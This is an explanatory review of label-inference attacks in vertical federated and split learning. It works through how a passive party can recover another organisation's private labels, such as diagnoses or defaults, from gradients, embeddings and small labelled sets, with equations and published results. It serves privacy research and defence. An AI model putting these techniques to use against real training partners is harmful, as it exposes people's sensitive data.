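# Label-Inference Attacks with Small Auxiliary Labelled Datasets in Vertical Federated and Split Learning

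## How vertical federated learning and split learning keep labels with one party

In vertical federated learning, several organisations train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The organisations hold different information about the same people, and only one of them holds the labels, which are the correct answers the model should learn to predict. In a label inference attack, one of the other organisations tries to work out those labels, sometimes starting with only a few dozen records whose labels it already knows.

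*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains the setting with the example of an insurance company that wants to predict how risky an applicant is to insure. The insurer has risk labels for its past customers but knows little else about them. A wearable-device company has activity data on many of the same people, and a clinic has their health records. Privacy law stops the three from pooling their files, so the wearable company and the clinic each run their own records through their own part of a neural network (a stack of layers of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called parameters). They send the insurer only the output, a list of numbers that no human could read as a health record. The insurer combines the lists to predict the risk. The insurer is called the active party, and the wearable company and the clinic are called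 passive parties.

### Horizontal and vertical training

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical Federated Learning*, trace federated learning to Google in 2016, where engineers wanted to train a model on millions of phones without collecting the phones' data. Each phone held the same kind of data about a different user. This original form is called horizontal federated learning. The US standards institute NIST explains the name by picturing all the data as one table. Horizontal lines cut the table into blocks of rows, so each participant has different rows but the same columns. In vertical federated learning, the lines are vertical, so each participant has different columns for the same rows.

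Two hospitals in different cities could use horizontal federated learning to predict a disease. Each has the same kind of medical records, with labels showing which of its own patients have the disease. They train copies of one model, a server averages the copies, and both hospitals receive the finished model, which either can run on any new patient. A hospital acting as an attacker might still want the other's records, but it would not need to steal the ability to predict the disease.

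A passive party in the vertical setting has neither labels nor a complete model, which is why label inference is mainly a vertical problem. Fu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, point out that this also makes the attack harder, since the attacker's fragment of the network cannot produce a prediction alone and the attacker receives gradients (explained below) only for that fragment. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning*, nonetheless judge vertical training to be more exposed than horizontal training, because its messages concern particular, identified records round after round, whereas a horizontal update blends many records and many steps.

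Vertical projects tend to involve a few organisations, most often two, from different industries. It is less clear how common they are. Liu, Kang and colleagues reported strong commercial growth, citing WeBank, a Chinese bank that worked with an invoice agency on risk models for business customers. But Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, found very few systems in real use.

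### One round of training

Before training, the parties must identify the people who appear in all their files. They usually use private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that finds the shared identifiers without revealing the others. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* notes that some versions reveal only the number of matches, but that federated systems often need the contents of the matching rows and so must use versions that reveal more. Even in the best case, the wearable company learns which of its users are in the insurer's training set, because it has to know whose data to process.

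Matching also seems to be the least realistic part of the textbook setting. Wu and colleagues sampled pairs of databases from a public collection built from Wikidata. Among the pairs related enough to be candidates for joint training, only 0.2% matched record for record, another 3.5% matched in part, and the rest had no exact matches. Wikidata tables are not very representative of customer files, though, and Wu and colleagues accept that exact matching is feasible where both sides hold something like a phone number. The insurer's case meets that condition.

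Now the round itself. Write $x_i^k$ for the features that party $k$ holds about record $i$. Party $k$ runs them through its bottom model $f_k$, which has parameters $\theta_k$, and gets an embedding, the list of numbers that it will send:

$$z_i^k = f_k(x_i^k;\theta_k)$$

The active party picks a small batch of record IDs, collects their embeddings, and joins each record's embeddings end to end into one list $z_i$. It feeds $z_i$ to its top model $g$, with parameters $\varphi$, and compares the prediction with the true label $y_i$. If the active party has its own features (the insurer presumably knows its customers' ages), it runs a bottom model on them too and adds that embedding to the list.

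The comparison produces a loss, a single number that is large when the predictions are bad. Over $N$ records it is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(g(z_i;\varphi),\,y_i\big)$$

For classification, $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The loss on a record is about 1.61 if that probability is 0.2, and about 0.11 if it is 0.9.

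Then everything runs backwards. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each quantity of interest, that gives how fast the loss would change if that quantity moved slightly. The active party computes the gradient for $\varphi$ and adjusts the top model so as to lower the loss. It also computes the gradient for each embedding, $\partial L/\partial z_i^k$, and sends that back to party $k$. Party $k$ finishes the calculation with the chain rule and takes a small step of size $\eta$:

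$$\nabla_{\theta_k} L = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i^k}\cdot\frac{\partial z_i^k}{\partial \theta_k}, \qquad \theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_k} L$$

The parties repeat this with new batches until the loss stops falling. When only one passive party matters, we can drop the indices and write $x$ for the features, $f$ for the bottom model, $z$ for the embedding, $g$ for the top model and $y$ for the label.

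In the last pair of equations, the wearable company computes the factor $\partial z_i^k/\partial \theta_k$ itself. The insurer sends the other factor, $\partial L/\partial z_i^k$, which it needs the label to compute. The labels never leave the insurer, but every update to the wearable company's bottom model depends on them. Fu and colleagues build their attack on this dependence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, doubt that the bottom model learns nearly as much about the labels as the attack's success suggests.

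### With a top model and without one

The arrangement just described applies split learning, in which different parties run different parts of one neural network and exchange only outputs and gradients at the cut. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) credits the idea to Gupta and Raskar in 2018 and to Vepakomma and colleagues in 2019. Typically, one party held all the data and others ran some of the layers to take over part of the computing, so split learning did not require vertically divided data. In the vertical version, each passive party has its own bottom model and the active party has the top model, and these models meet at the cut layer.

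A simpler design has no top model. Each party's bottom model runs all the way to the end and outputs one score per class, and the server only adds up the scores:

$$o_i = \sum_k f_k(x_i^k;\theta_k)$$

The class with the highest total is the prediction. The server has no trainable parameters, so all learning happens in the bottom models. Fu and colleagues describe a trusted outside server in both designs, but such a server is hard to arrange in practice, and the party with the labels normally runs the server.

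| | Active party runs a top model | Server only sums the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A passive party sends | an embedding from a middle layer | one score for each class |
| A passive party receives | the gradient at the cut layer | the gradient at the final output |
| A passive party keeps | its features and its trained bottom model | its features and its trained bottom model |
| The active party sees | all embeddings, the labels, the predictions | all scores, the labels, the predictions |

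The difference in the second row matters a great deal to an attacker, because the signs of the gradient at the final output are enough to reveal the true class. The first row also involves a smaller leak, since a party that must output one score per class knows how many classes there are. With a top model, the party need not know this, and Zhao and colleagues stress that the active party does not have to tell its partners what the model is for. The wearable company might know that it is helping an insurer but not whether the label has two values or ten.

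Researchers use the terms "splitVFL" and "aggVFL" in two different ways. Liu, Kang and colleagues call the design with a trainable top model "splitVFL" and the design without one "aggVFL". Liu, Xu and colleagues use the terms to indicate whether the active party has its own features.

Both designs still need the passive parties after training ends because no party holds the whole model, whereas a participant in horizontal learning can use the finished model alone. When a new applicant comes to the insurer, the insurer sends the applicant's ID to the wearable company and the clinic, each computes an embedding from its own records, and the insurer combines the embeddings. The insurer therefore cannot drop a partner it has come to distrust without retraining. The partner also keeps a working bottom model, which it can run on anyone whose features it holds, including people who were never in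 the training set.

### Attackers, and what they are after

An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol. It sends correct embeddings and applies the gradients as agreed, then infers what it can from what it has legitimately received. The insurer has no misbehaviour to detect, because the attack takes place on the wearable company's own computers and may begin only after training is over. A malicious attacker departs from the protocol. It may send false embeddings, alter its own training procedure or tamper with gradients, but it usually has to limit this interference because the other parties will look for the cause if the joint model stops working.

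Yu and colleagues also call these two types "passive" and "active" attackers, which is confusing because the parties already have those names. The attacker in label inference is always a passive party. Fu and colleagues use "active" label inference attack to mean an attack by a passive party that has turned malicious. A malicious passive party can also have goals other than learning the labels, such as planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the finished model give an answer the attacker chose.

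Labels may be intimate facts about people or commercially valuable data. Fu and colleagues describe one hospital with CT scans and lung cancer diagnoses, and a second with MRI scans of the same patients. Taking part in the training gives the second hospital no right to the diagnoses. In lending, the label may be whether a customer defaulted. *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a shopping mall that trains a model with a video platform and a bank, where the label is whether a customer buys a tie. Buying a tie is not very private, but a record of who buys what is a commercial asset, and the mall has little reason to give it to its partners. Passive parties are typically paid to take part and do not get the finished model. A partner with the labels could set up a competing service or sell the labels to others.

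A stolen label can also help an attacker infer other data. Fu and colleagues tested this on a breast cancer dataset of 569 patients. Their attacker first inferred whether each tumour was malignant, with 86% accuracy. It then used the inferred diagnosis to help guess another measurement it did not hold, which raised its accuracy on that measurement from 64% to 72%.

### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of records for which the joint model or an attacker guesses the label correctly. The joint model's accuracy is called main task accuracy. Some experiments with many classes instead use top-5 accuracy, which counts a guess as correct if the true class is among the five the model ranks highest.

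An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the accuracy someone could get without looking at the features. With ten equally common classes, the chance level is 10%. With a hundred, it is 1%, or 5% for top-5 accuracy. With two, it is 50% if they are equally common, but in medicine, credit and advertising they seldom are.

One of the datasets on which Fu and colleagues tested their attack shows how far off 50% can be. It consists of 277,524 small image patches from breast tissue, of which 198,738 show no cancer of the relevant type and 78,786 do. Someone who answered "no cancer" every time would be right for 71.6% of the patches and would have learned nothing. For this dataset Fu and colleagues therefore report the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the attacker's "cancer" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the real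 cancer patches that the attacker finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Someone who always answers "no cancer" finds no cancer patches and scores 0. But 0 is not the chance level, because someone who always answers "cancer" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.284 (78,786 out of 277,524), which gives an F1 score of 0.44. An attacker's F1 score on these images therefore has to be well above 0.44 to be evidence that the attack can infer labels. The 0.44 figure assumes that the score is for the cancer class, as is usual with two classes, and that the records in the experiment keep the proportions of the full dataset. Averaging F1 over both classes would change this baseline.

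## What an attacker without labels is assumed to have

A passive party joins the training without labels, but in most published attacks it has some outside knowledge about them. *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds: a few labelled records, the proportions of the labels, the number of classes, or just the fact that one class is much rarer than another. An attack's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the attacker started with.

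### The auxiliary labelled set

The auxiliary labelled set is the few records whose true labels the attacker has obtained outside the protocol. With $m$ such records, it is

$$A = \{(x_j, y_j)\}_{j=1}^{m}, \qquad m \ll N$$

The features $x_j$ are only the attacker's own, and $N$ is again the number of training records. Fu and colleagues use the set for model completion, in which the attacker adds a classifier to its trained bottom model and fine-tunes the whole on these records. They gave their attacker the following sets:

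| Dataset | Classes | Training records | Known labels per class | Known labels in all | Share of training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 50,000 | 4 | 40 | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 50,000 | 4 | 400 | 0.8% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 10 | 180,000 | 4 | 40 | 0.02% |
| Yahoo Answers (text) | 10 | 50,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.2% |
| Criteo (advertising) | 2 | 80,000 | 50 | 100 | 0.13% |
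| Breast tissue images | 2 | 69,181 | 35 | 70 | 0.1% |

Later papers tend to repeat the figures that sound smallest. *LADSG* (2025), which proposes a defence, gives 0.08% of the training labels as its example of what such an attacker has. That figure is for CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-100 attacker had ten times that share. The number of labels per class is more informative than the percentage, which falls as the active party's dataset grows even though the labels are no easier for the attacker to get.

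Every class appears equally often in these sets. This is a stronger assumption than just having a few dozen labels. Only about 28% of the breast tissue patches show cancer, so getting 35 cancer patches by random selection would take about 123 labels. Seeing each class at least once takes about 29 random labels on average with ten equally common classes, and about 519 with a hundred. The attacker must therefore either collect more labels than it uses or know in advance which records to ask about.

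The records can come from outside the insurer's training set, provided that the label means the same thing. The attacker must know the list of classes, because the classifier it adds has one output for each class.

### Where the labels might come from

Fu and colleagues think a small labelled set is easy to get, and suggest that a company could buy the labels from its employees. Presumably these employees are also customers of the active party and can report their own labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, say that balanced labelled records can be "difficult or impossible to obtain" in real applications. Neither group tests its claim, and how hard the labels are to get probably depends on the industry.

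Suppose a retailer supplies features to a bank whose labels show which borrowers defaulted. Some of the retailer's staff will have loans with the bank and know whether they defaulted. But defaults are rare. In a credit dataset used in *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), one class outnumbers the other by about ten to one. At that ratio, the retailer would have to ask around 550 borrowers to find 50 in the rarer class, and people who have defaulted may not want to tell their employer. Public insolvency registers could supply some names where they exist, though insolvency is not quite the same as defaulting on this bank's loan. If the label is the bank's internal risk rating, the retailer can't get it from either its staff or the registers.

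A hospital is an easier target. In Fu and colleagues' lung cancer example, the second hospital treats the same patients whose diagnoses it wants. It has probably already received some of those diagnoses in referral letters and follow-up notes, and it would need only a few dozen. Its own employees would be a poor source of labels, because few of them will have had both the scan and the disease.

In advertising, the attacker can make its own labels. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a media platform that shows a company's advertisements and charges for each resulting purchase. The platform knows what people watched, and the company knows what they bought. The platform could tell fifty employees to click and buy, which is inexpensive if the product is. However, a classifier might learn the wrong pattern from these purchases, because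 the employees' viewing histories are not those of interested customers.

So the assumption seems reasonable for the hospital, feasible but messy for the advertising platform, and doubtful for the bank's partner.

### Grouping records and naming the groups

An attacker with fewer labels faces two separate problems, sorting the records into groups that match the classes and identifying which class each group represents. Much of the research on attacks "without auxiliary data" concerns the sorting.

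Overall label proportions can help with both. Liu, Lou and colleagues describe ExPLoit, a 2023 attack by Kariyappa and Qureshi in which the attacker invents a substitute top model and a substitute label for every record. The attacker adjusts the model and labels until they reproduce the gradients it received, while keeping the labels in the known proportions. If 3% of viewers buy, about 3% of the invented labels must be "buy". Proportions cannot distinguish two classes of equal size, because swapping their names leaves the proportions unchanged.

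Liu, Lou and colleagues also describe an attack by Bai and colleagues (2023) that needs a few known records of the class of interest. The attacker sends a known record's embedding in place of an unknown record's. The gradient that comes back is large if the two records belong to different classes, because the prediction then disagrees with the label that the active party holds, and small if they share a class. The attacker can thus tell which records belong to that class, but it is no longer honest-but-curious because it sends false embeddings.

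### Direct label inference

If the server only sums the parties' outputs, the attacker needs no labels to sort the training records. The protocol itself hands it gradients at the output layer. Write $o_j^k$ for party $k$'s score for class $j$ on one record, and $o_j = \sum_k o_j^k$ for the total. The server turns the totals into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_l e^{o_l}}$$

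If the true class is $c$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = -\log p_c = -o_c + \log \sum_l e^{o_l}$$

Differentiating the second term with respect to $o_j$ gives $p_j$. The first term contributes $-1$ if $j$ is the true class and 0 otherwise. Because $o_j$ is a plain sum, a small change in one party's score changes the total by the same amount, so every party receives the same gradient:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_j^k} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_j} = p_j - y_j$$

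where $y_j$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so this number is negative at the true class and positive everywhere else.

Suppose the summed outputs are $(2, 1, 0)$ and the second class is true. The softmax gives about $(0.67, 0.24, 0.09)$, and subtracting the one-hot label $(0, 1, 0)$ gives a gradient of about $(0.67, -0.76, 0.09)$. The attacker can read the label from the position of the negative entry, even though the model predicted the first class. The attacker does not need to know what the other parties sent.

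Fu and colleagues got 100% accuracy with this method on all six of their datasets, as expected, since the result follows from the algebra. At one step, their derivation puts only the attacker's scores in the softmax. Liu, Zou and colleagues use the summed scores and get the same signs. Weighting the classes differently in the loss does not help the active party, because multiplying by a positive weight does not change a sign.

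A top model blocks this method because the attacker then receives the gradient for its embedding $z$. If the top model is a single layer with weight matrix $W$, that gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = W^{\top}(p - y)$$

Each entry is now a weighted sum of the errors for all the classes, and only the active party knows the weights. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, which feed the three class scores with weights $(1, 2, -1)$ and $(-1, -1, 0)$. The gradient from the example becomes about $(-0.94, 0.09)$. The minus sign no longer gives any information about the class, and there are only two entries for three classes.

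Direct inference works only on training records, because the active party sends no gradients when it uses the finished model. Fu and colleagues point out that the attacker can then use the labels it has inferred as an auxiliary labelled set for model completion, and so label people who were not in the training data. This attacker does not need to buy labels, and its auxiliary set can include every training record, rather than only forty.

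Strictly, the attacker has only the position of each record's class in the list of outputs. The insurer may have told its partners that position two means "high risk", or it may have told them only to send three scores. In the second case, the attacker still needs an example of each class, or some other clue, to work out which class each position represents.

### Norm and direction scoring

With a top model in place, a two-class task can still leak labels through the gradients. Li and colleagues studied a top model $h$ that turns the embedding into a single score for the positive class, such as "will buy". The gradient that the attacker receives for record $i$ is

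$$g_i = (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla h(z_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of a purchase and $y_i$ is 1 if the person bought.

Norm scoring uses the length of $g_i$. Purchases are hard to predict because even interested viewers often don't buy, but the model can be quite sure that people with no interest won't. Suppose the model gives a buyer a purchase probability of 0.2 and a non-buyer 0.05. The factor in brackets is then $-0.8$ for the buyer and $0.05$ for the non-buyer, so if $\nabla h$ has about the same length for both, the buyer's gradient is about sixteen times as long.

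Direction scoring uses the sign of the same factor, which is negative for buyers and positive for non-buyers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, $\nabla h$ pointed in broadly the same direction for any two records, so two gradients formed an acute angle if they came from the same class and an obtuse angle if they came from different classes. The attacker can compare a record's gradient with all the others. If more than half lie within 90 degrees of it, the record belongs to the more common class.

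Li and colleagues measured the attacks by "leak AUC", the chance that a random positive record scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is complete leakage. On Criteo, norm scoring stayed above 0.9 over the first 500 training steps they plotted, and direction scoring reached 1. On skin cancer images, both were close to 1 throughout training. The direction results come from a test that gave the attacker the gradient of one known positive record in each batch, which is more information than the counting method needs.

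To match its two groups to the two classes by counting, the attacker only needs to know which class is rarer. Li and colleagues argue that this is usually obvious, because most people do not have a given disease and conversion rates in online advertising rarely exceed 30%. The advertising example is convincing. The disease example is less clear-cut, because a hospital's training set contains people whom a doctor had some reason to scan, and the disease may be far more common among them than in the population.

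### Clustering gradients and embeddings

Clustering extends the idea to any number of classes. *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* (Liu and Lyu, 2022) uses K-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into $K$ groups. The attacker starts each group's centre at one labelled example, assigns every other record to the group with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group's members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. For gradients, the attacker first scales every vector to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so vectors that are closer together are more similar in direction.

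The attacker can apply the attack to gradients during training or to its own embeddings afterwards. In the experiments, one party held the whole image, which is more than a passive party would usually have. The embeddings come from a cut at the last layer. The table gives the share of records that the attack labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Classes | Gradients, cut at the last layer | Gradients, cut just after the input | Embeddings, training records | Embeddings, new records |
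|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 100% | 99.9% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 100% | 99.5% | 62.1% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100% | 74.5% | 99.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100% | 22.1% | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Dogs vs. Cats | 2 | 100% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 87.6% |
| Cancer tissue | 2 | 100% | 96.4% | 99.7% | 85.0% |

Gradients leak more than embeddings, which makes sense because the active party computes gradients from the labels. For new records, the attacker can use only embeddings, and the attack depends on how good the joint model is. The CIFAR-100 model classified only half of new images correctly. Its embeddings of training images still clustered well, probably because the network had partly memorised those images.

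*Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) reports a similar limit for a two-class attack that separates embeddings with a matrix decomposition. In its experiments, the leak AUC never exceeded the joint model's AUC on test data. But adding noise to the gradients did not stop the leak, and at one noise level the leak AUC at the last two layers was still close to 0.75.

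Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that such attacks work on embeddings only when the classes already differ in the attacker's own features.

Liu and Lyu's attacker must know the list of classes and have one labelled example of each. These examples are still an auxiliary labelled set, though the smallest that covers every class, with two records for cats and dogs and a hundred for CIFAR-100. Liu and Lyu note that the attacker does not need the examples if the classes differ enough in size, because it can then match the largest group to the most common label, the second largest to the second most common, and so on. This matching does not work for ten equally common digits.

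### Inference from encrypted, averaged gradients

Hiding individual gradients is one way to stop attacks on them. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the protocol that Liu, Zou and colleagues attacked, the parties encrypt everything they exchange about individual records, and a trusted third party decrypts only the final result. The passive party sees the gradient for its own parameters, averaged over a whole batch.

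The server in this protocol has no top model, so the attacker's last layer produces the class scores. For one class, let $u_i$ be the hidden error $p - y$ on record $i$, and let $a_i$ be the list of $M$ numbers that enters the attacker's last layer for that record. The attacker computes $a_i$ itself. After multiplying by the batch size $B$, the gradient that it receives for the class's weights is

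$$q = \sum_{i=1}^{B} u_i\, a_i$$

This gives $M$ equations in $B$ unknowns. Suppose a batch has two records, with $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (1, 1)$, and $q = (-0.3, 0.4)$. The second entry gives $u_2 = 0.4$, and the first then gives $u_1 = -0.7$. Record 1 has the negative error, so it belongs to this class. In general, the attacker recovers every label despite the averaging if the batch is no larger than $M$ and no record's $a_i$ is a linear combination of the others'.

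Larger batches leave more unknowns than equations, so Liu, Zou and colleagues' attacker uses gradient inversion. It guesses the labels and the other party's outputs, computes the gradient they would have produced, and adjusts the guesses until that gradient matches the real one. An approximate solution is often good enough because the attacker needs only the signs of the errors. On CIFAR-10, the attack recovered 97.7% of labels with batches of 128, 93.4% with 512 and 89.3% with 2,048. On CIFAR-100, it recovered 99.9%, 96.9% and 92.2% at the same batch sizes.

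These figures are much higher than the 69.8% that model completion reached on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class. But model completion works when there is a top model, and the equations above hold only when there isn't one. As with direct inference, the attacker recovers labels as positions in a list and needs outside information to tell which class each position represents.

### The Label Enumeration Attack

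In March 2026, Jiang and colleagues published an attack that they say needs no auxiliary data, with or without a top model. The attacker clusters its own features into as many groups as there are classes, then tries every way of assigning the labels to the groups. With three classes, there are six ways.

For each assignment, the attacker makes a copy of its bottom model, adds an invented top layer if the real system has a top model, and trains the copy for one round as if the assigned labels were true. It then uses cosine similarity to compare the resulting gradient with the one from the first round of the real joint training. A correct assignment should push the bottom model in nearly the same direction as the real labels did. The attacker keeps the copy whose gradient matches best and finishes training it.

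The first round matters because fully trained networks can make similar predictions with very different parameters. On a breast cancer dataset with a logistic regression model and a top model, an attacker comparing the trained parameters would have chosen the wrong assignment, which had a similarity of 0.946, over the right one, which had 0.705. With first-round gradients, the similarity was 0.972 for the right assignment and $-0.723$ for the wrong one.

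Trying everything soon becomes impossible, because $n$ classes have $n!$ assignments, and ten classes have 3,628,800. Jiang and colleagues therefore label two clusters at a time. With ten labels available, the first pair has $10 \times 9 = 90$ possible assignments. The attacker picks the best, removes those two labels, and has $8 \times 7 = 56$ for the next pair. For an even number of classes, the total is

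$$n(n-1) + (n-2)(n-3) + \dots + 2 \times 1 = \frac{n(n+2)(2n-1)}{12}$$

which grows roughly as $n^3$. Ten classes need 190 models. This took 82 minutes on the MNIST digits, where Jiang and colleagues estimate that the full search would have taken about three years. The saving has a price, since a mistake on an early pair uses up labels that later clusters need.

With a top model, the attack labelled 98.3% of records correctly for three digits, 88.9% for five and 82.8% for all ten. On the breast cancer data it got between 91.5% and 96.4%. On the credit data it got 94.0% with a neural network, but one class there is about ten times as common as the other, so always guessing the more common class would score about 91%. With logistic regression, the attack got 81.2%, which is worse than that guess. Jiang and colleagues claim a 50% to 90% improvement over the best existing attacks, but they ran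 model completion without any labelled records, which reduced it to guessing.

The attack depends on features that cluster well. When the attacker held only one of the ten credit features, its clusters were 48.7% accurate and its final labels 50.8%. The attack also assumes that the top model's weights start out positive and that the attacker starts its invented layer the same way. For two classes and a single output score, this is enough to tell which label raises the score. Jiang and colleagues' argument about signs doesn't explain why the attack would also work for ten classes, because the attacker's invented weights for "class 3" have no connection to the active party's. The result on ten digit classes therefore needs replication.

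The attacker must also know the task, the number of classes and what each label number means. The active party can hide what the numbers mean by secretly renumbering the classes before training. On the breast cancer data, this reduced an attacker with no labelled records to guessing. A labelled example from one of the two classes undid this protection, because once the attacker knows which class one cluster belongs to, the other cluster must belong to the remaining class.

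## Training a label-inference model from a trained bottom model

Forty labelled photographs are far too few to train a good image classifier from scratch. Model completion therefore starts with the bottom model that the attacker keeps after joint training. Fu and colleagues, who presented the attack at USENIX Security 2022, reasoned that this model should already turn the attacker's features into embeddings that differ from class to class. The attacker might then need only a few labelled examples to learn which embeddings go with which class.

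### Completing the model

The attacker takes its bottom model $f$, with the parameters $\theta$ that it learned in the joint training, and puts new layers on top. Fu and colleagues call these layers the inference head. The head $h$ has parameters $\psi$, which start at random values, and it ends in one output per class. The complete model is

$$F(x) = h\big(f(x;\theta);\psi\big)$$

The head predicts the same labels as the active party's top model, but from fewer inputs. The insurer's top model takes embeddings from both the wearable company and the clinic, whereas the wearable company's head takes only the wearable company's embeddings. If the clinic's records hold most of the information that predicts the risk, fine-tuning the head can't make up for not having them.

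Next comes the fine-tuning. *VMask* (2025), which proposes a defence against the attack, writes the attacker's data for this step as

$$D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{m} \cup \{x_i\}_{i=m+1}^{N}$$

The attacker trains on the auxiliary labelled set and the rest of its own training records, which are unlabelled. It already has these records because it needed their features for the joint training. It adjusts $\theta$ and $\psi$ together on both sets, so the bottom model continues to change, now on the attacker's own computers.

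The wearable company could then use $F$ to predict an insurance risk for every user of its devices. It needs only the bottom model from the end of training, not stored gradients.

### Learning from records without labels

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on labelled and unlabelled records together. It helps when records of the same class lie close together. A few labelled records then show which class each cluster belongs to, and the thousands of unlabelled records show the gaps between clusters, where the classifier can put its boundaries.

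Fu and colleagues used MixMatch, a method that Berthelot and colleagues published in 2019. Their only change was to leave out the altered copies of each image, such as flipped or cropped ones, that the original also trains on. They did this because a flipped photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but there is no obvious equivalent for a row of advertising data.

Each training step takes a batch of labelled records and an equally large batch of unlabelled ones. The current model first guesses a label for every unlabelled record, in the form of a probability for each class. The attacker then sharpens the guess, which means making the likeliest classes likelier still. For a guess $p$ over $C$ classes, the sharpened probability of class $i$ is

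$$\text{Sharpen}(p, T)_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j^{1/T}}$$

$T$ is called the temperature, and a value below 1 sharpens the prediction. Fu and colleagues set it to 0.8, which makes the exponent $1/T$ equal to 1.25. Suppose the model predicts $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ for a record. Raising each number to the power 1.25 gives about 0.420, 0.222 and 0.134, and dividing by their sum, 0.776, gives about $(0.54, 0.29, 0.17)$. This change is small compared with a temperature of 0.5, which would have given about $(0.66, 0.24, 0.11)$. But the sharpening repeats, because the model trains towards the sharpened prediction and its next prediction is then sharpened again.

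The attacker then mixes records in pairs. It pools the two batches, shuffles them, and gives every record a random partner from the pool. It draws a weight $w$ between 0.5 and 1 for each pair, and averages both the features and the labels:

$$x' = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2, \qquad p' = w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2$$

If a labelled record of the first class is mixed with the unlabelled record above using $w = 0.9$, the mixed record has the label $(0.95, 0.03, 0.02)$. Since $w$ is never below 0.5, each mixed record is at least as close to the original as to its partner. A network can easily memorise forty fixed examples. Mixing makes this harder by giving it slightly different examples at every step, and also trains it to change its predictions gradually between records.

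Write $X'$ for the mixed records that started out labelled and $U'$ for those that started out unlabelled. The loss has a part for each:

$$L = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{(x,p)\in X'} \text{CE}\big(p, F(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda_U\,\frac{1}{C\,|U'|}\sum_{(u,q)\in U'} \lVert q - F(u)\rVert^2$$

The labelled part of the loss is the cross-entropy, as in the joint training. The unlabelled part is the squared difference between the guessed label and the model's prediction, averaged over the classes. The guesses don't outweigh the real labels even though Fu and colleagues set $\lambda_U$ to 50, because the squared differences are tiny. If the target is the sharpened guess above and the model still predicts $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, the unlabelled part is about 0.0009, or 0.04 after multiplying by 50. A labelled record whose true class gets a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69.

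Squared error also limits the harm from wrong guesses, because the loss for one record can't exceed $2/C$ before the weighting, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. But a model that confuses cats with dogs will still label many cats "dog" and then train on those mistakes, so the method depends on a fairly good starting point.

Words cannot be averaged the way pixels can, so for text Fu and colleagues used MixText, a 2020 method by Chen, Yang and Yang that mixes values in the network's hidden layers.

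### Results on six datasets

Fu and colleagues ran most of their experiments with two parties. For the three image datasets, they cut each image down the middle and gave the attacker the left half. For Yahoo Answers, a set of questions and answers sorted by topic, they split each text into two paragraphs. For Criteo, which records whether people clicked on advertisements, they hashed 39 features into 8,192 positions, then gave each party half of the positions. They acknowledge that splitting the features before hashing would be more realistic, but they wanted to ensure that both parties held useful information.

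The breast tissue images are the most favourable case for an attacker because both parties received patches from the same patient with the same label, so the attacker had complete pictures of the tissue. An attacking hospital that has MRI scans and whose partner has CT scans could do worse.

For images, every bottom model was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and the top model had four layers. Most of the joint network was therefore on the passive side.

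The table shows the results when the attacker followed the protocol throughout. Scores are accuracies unless marked otherwise, and the joint model's score is for new records.

| Dataset | Known labels | Chance level | Joint model | Attack, training records | Attack, new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 10% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (top-5) | 400 | 5% | 75.1% | 62.7% | 43.2% |
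| CINIC-10 | 40 | 10% | 73.7% | 72.1% | 54.4% |
| Yahoo Answers | 100 | 10% | 71.7% | 63.4% | 63.7% |
| Criteo | 100 | probably about 50% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Breast tissue (F1) | 70 | 0.44 | 0.834 | 0.761 | 0.752 |

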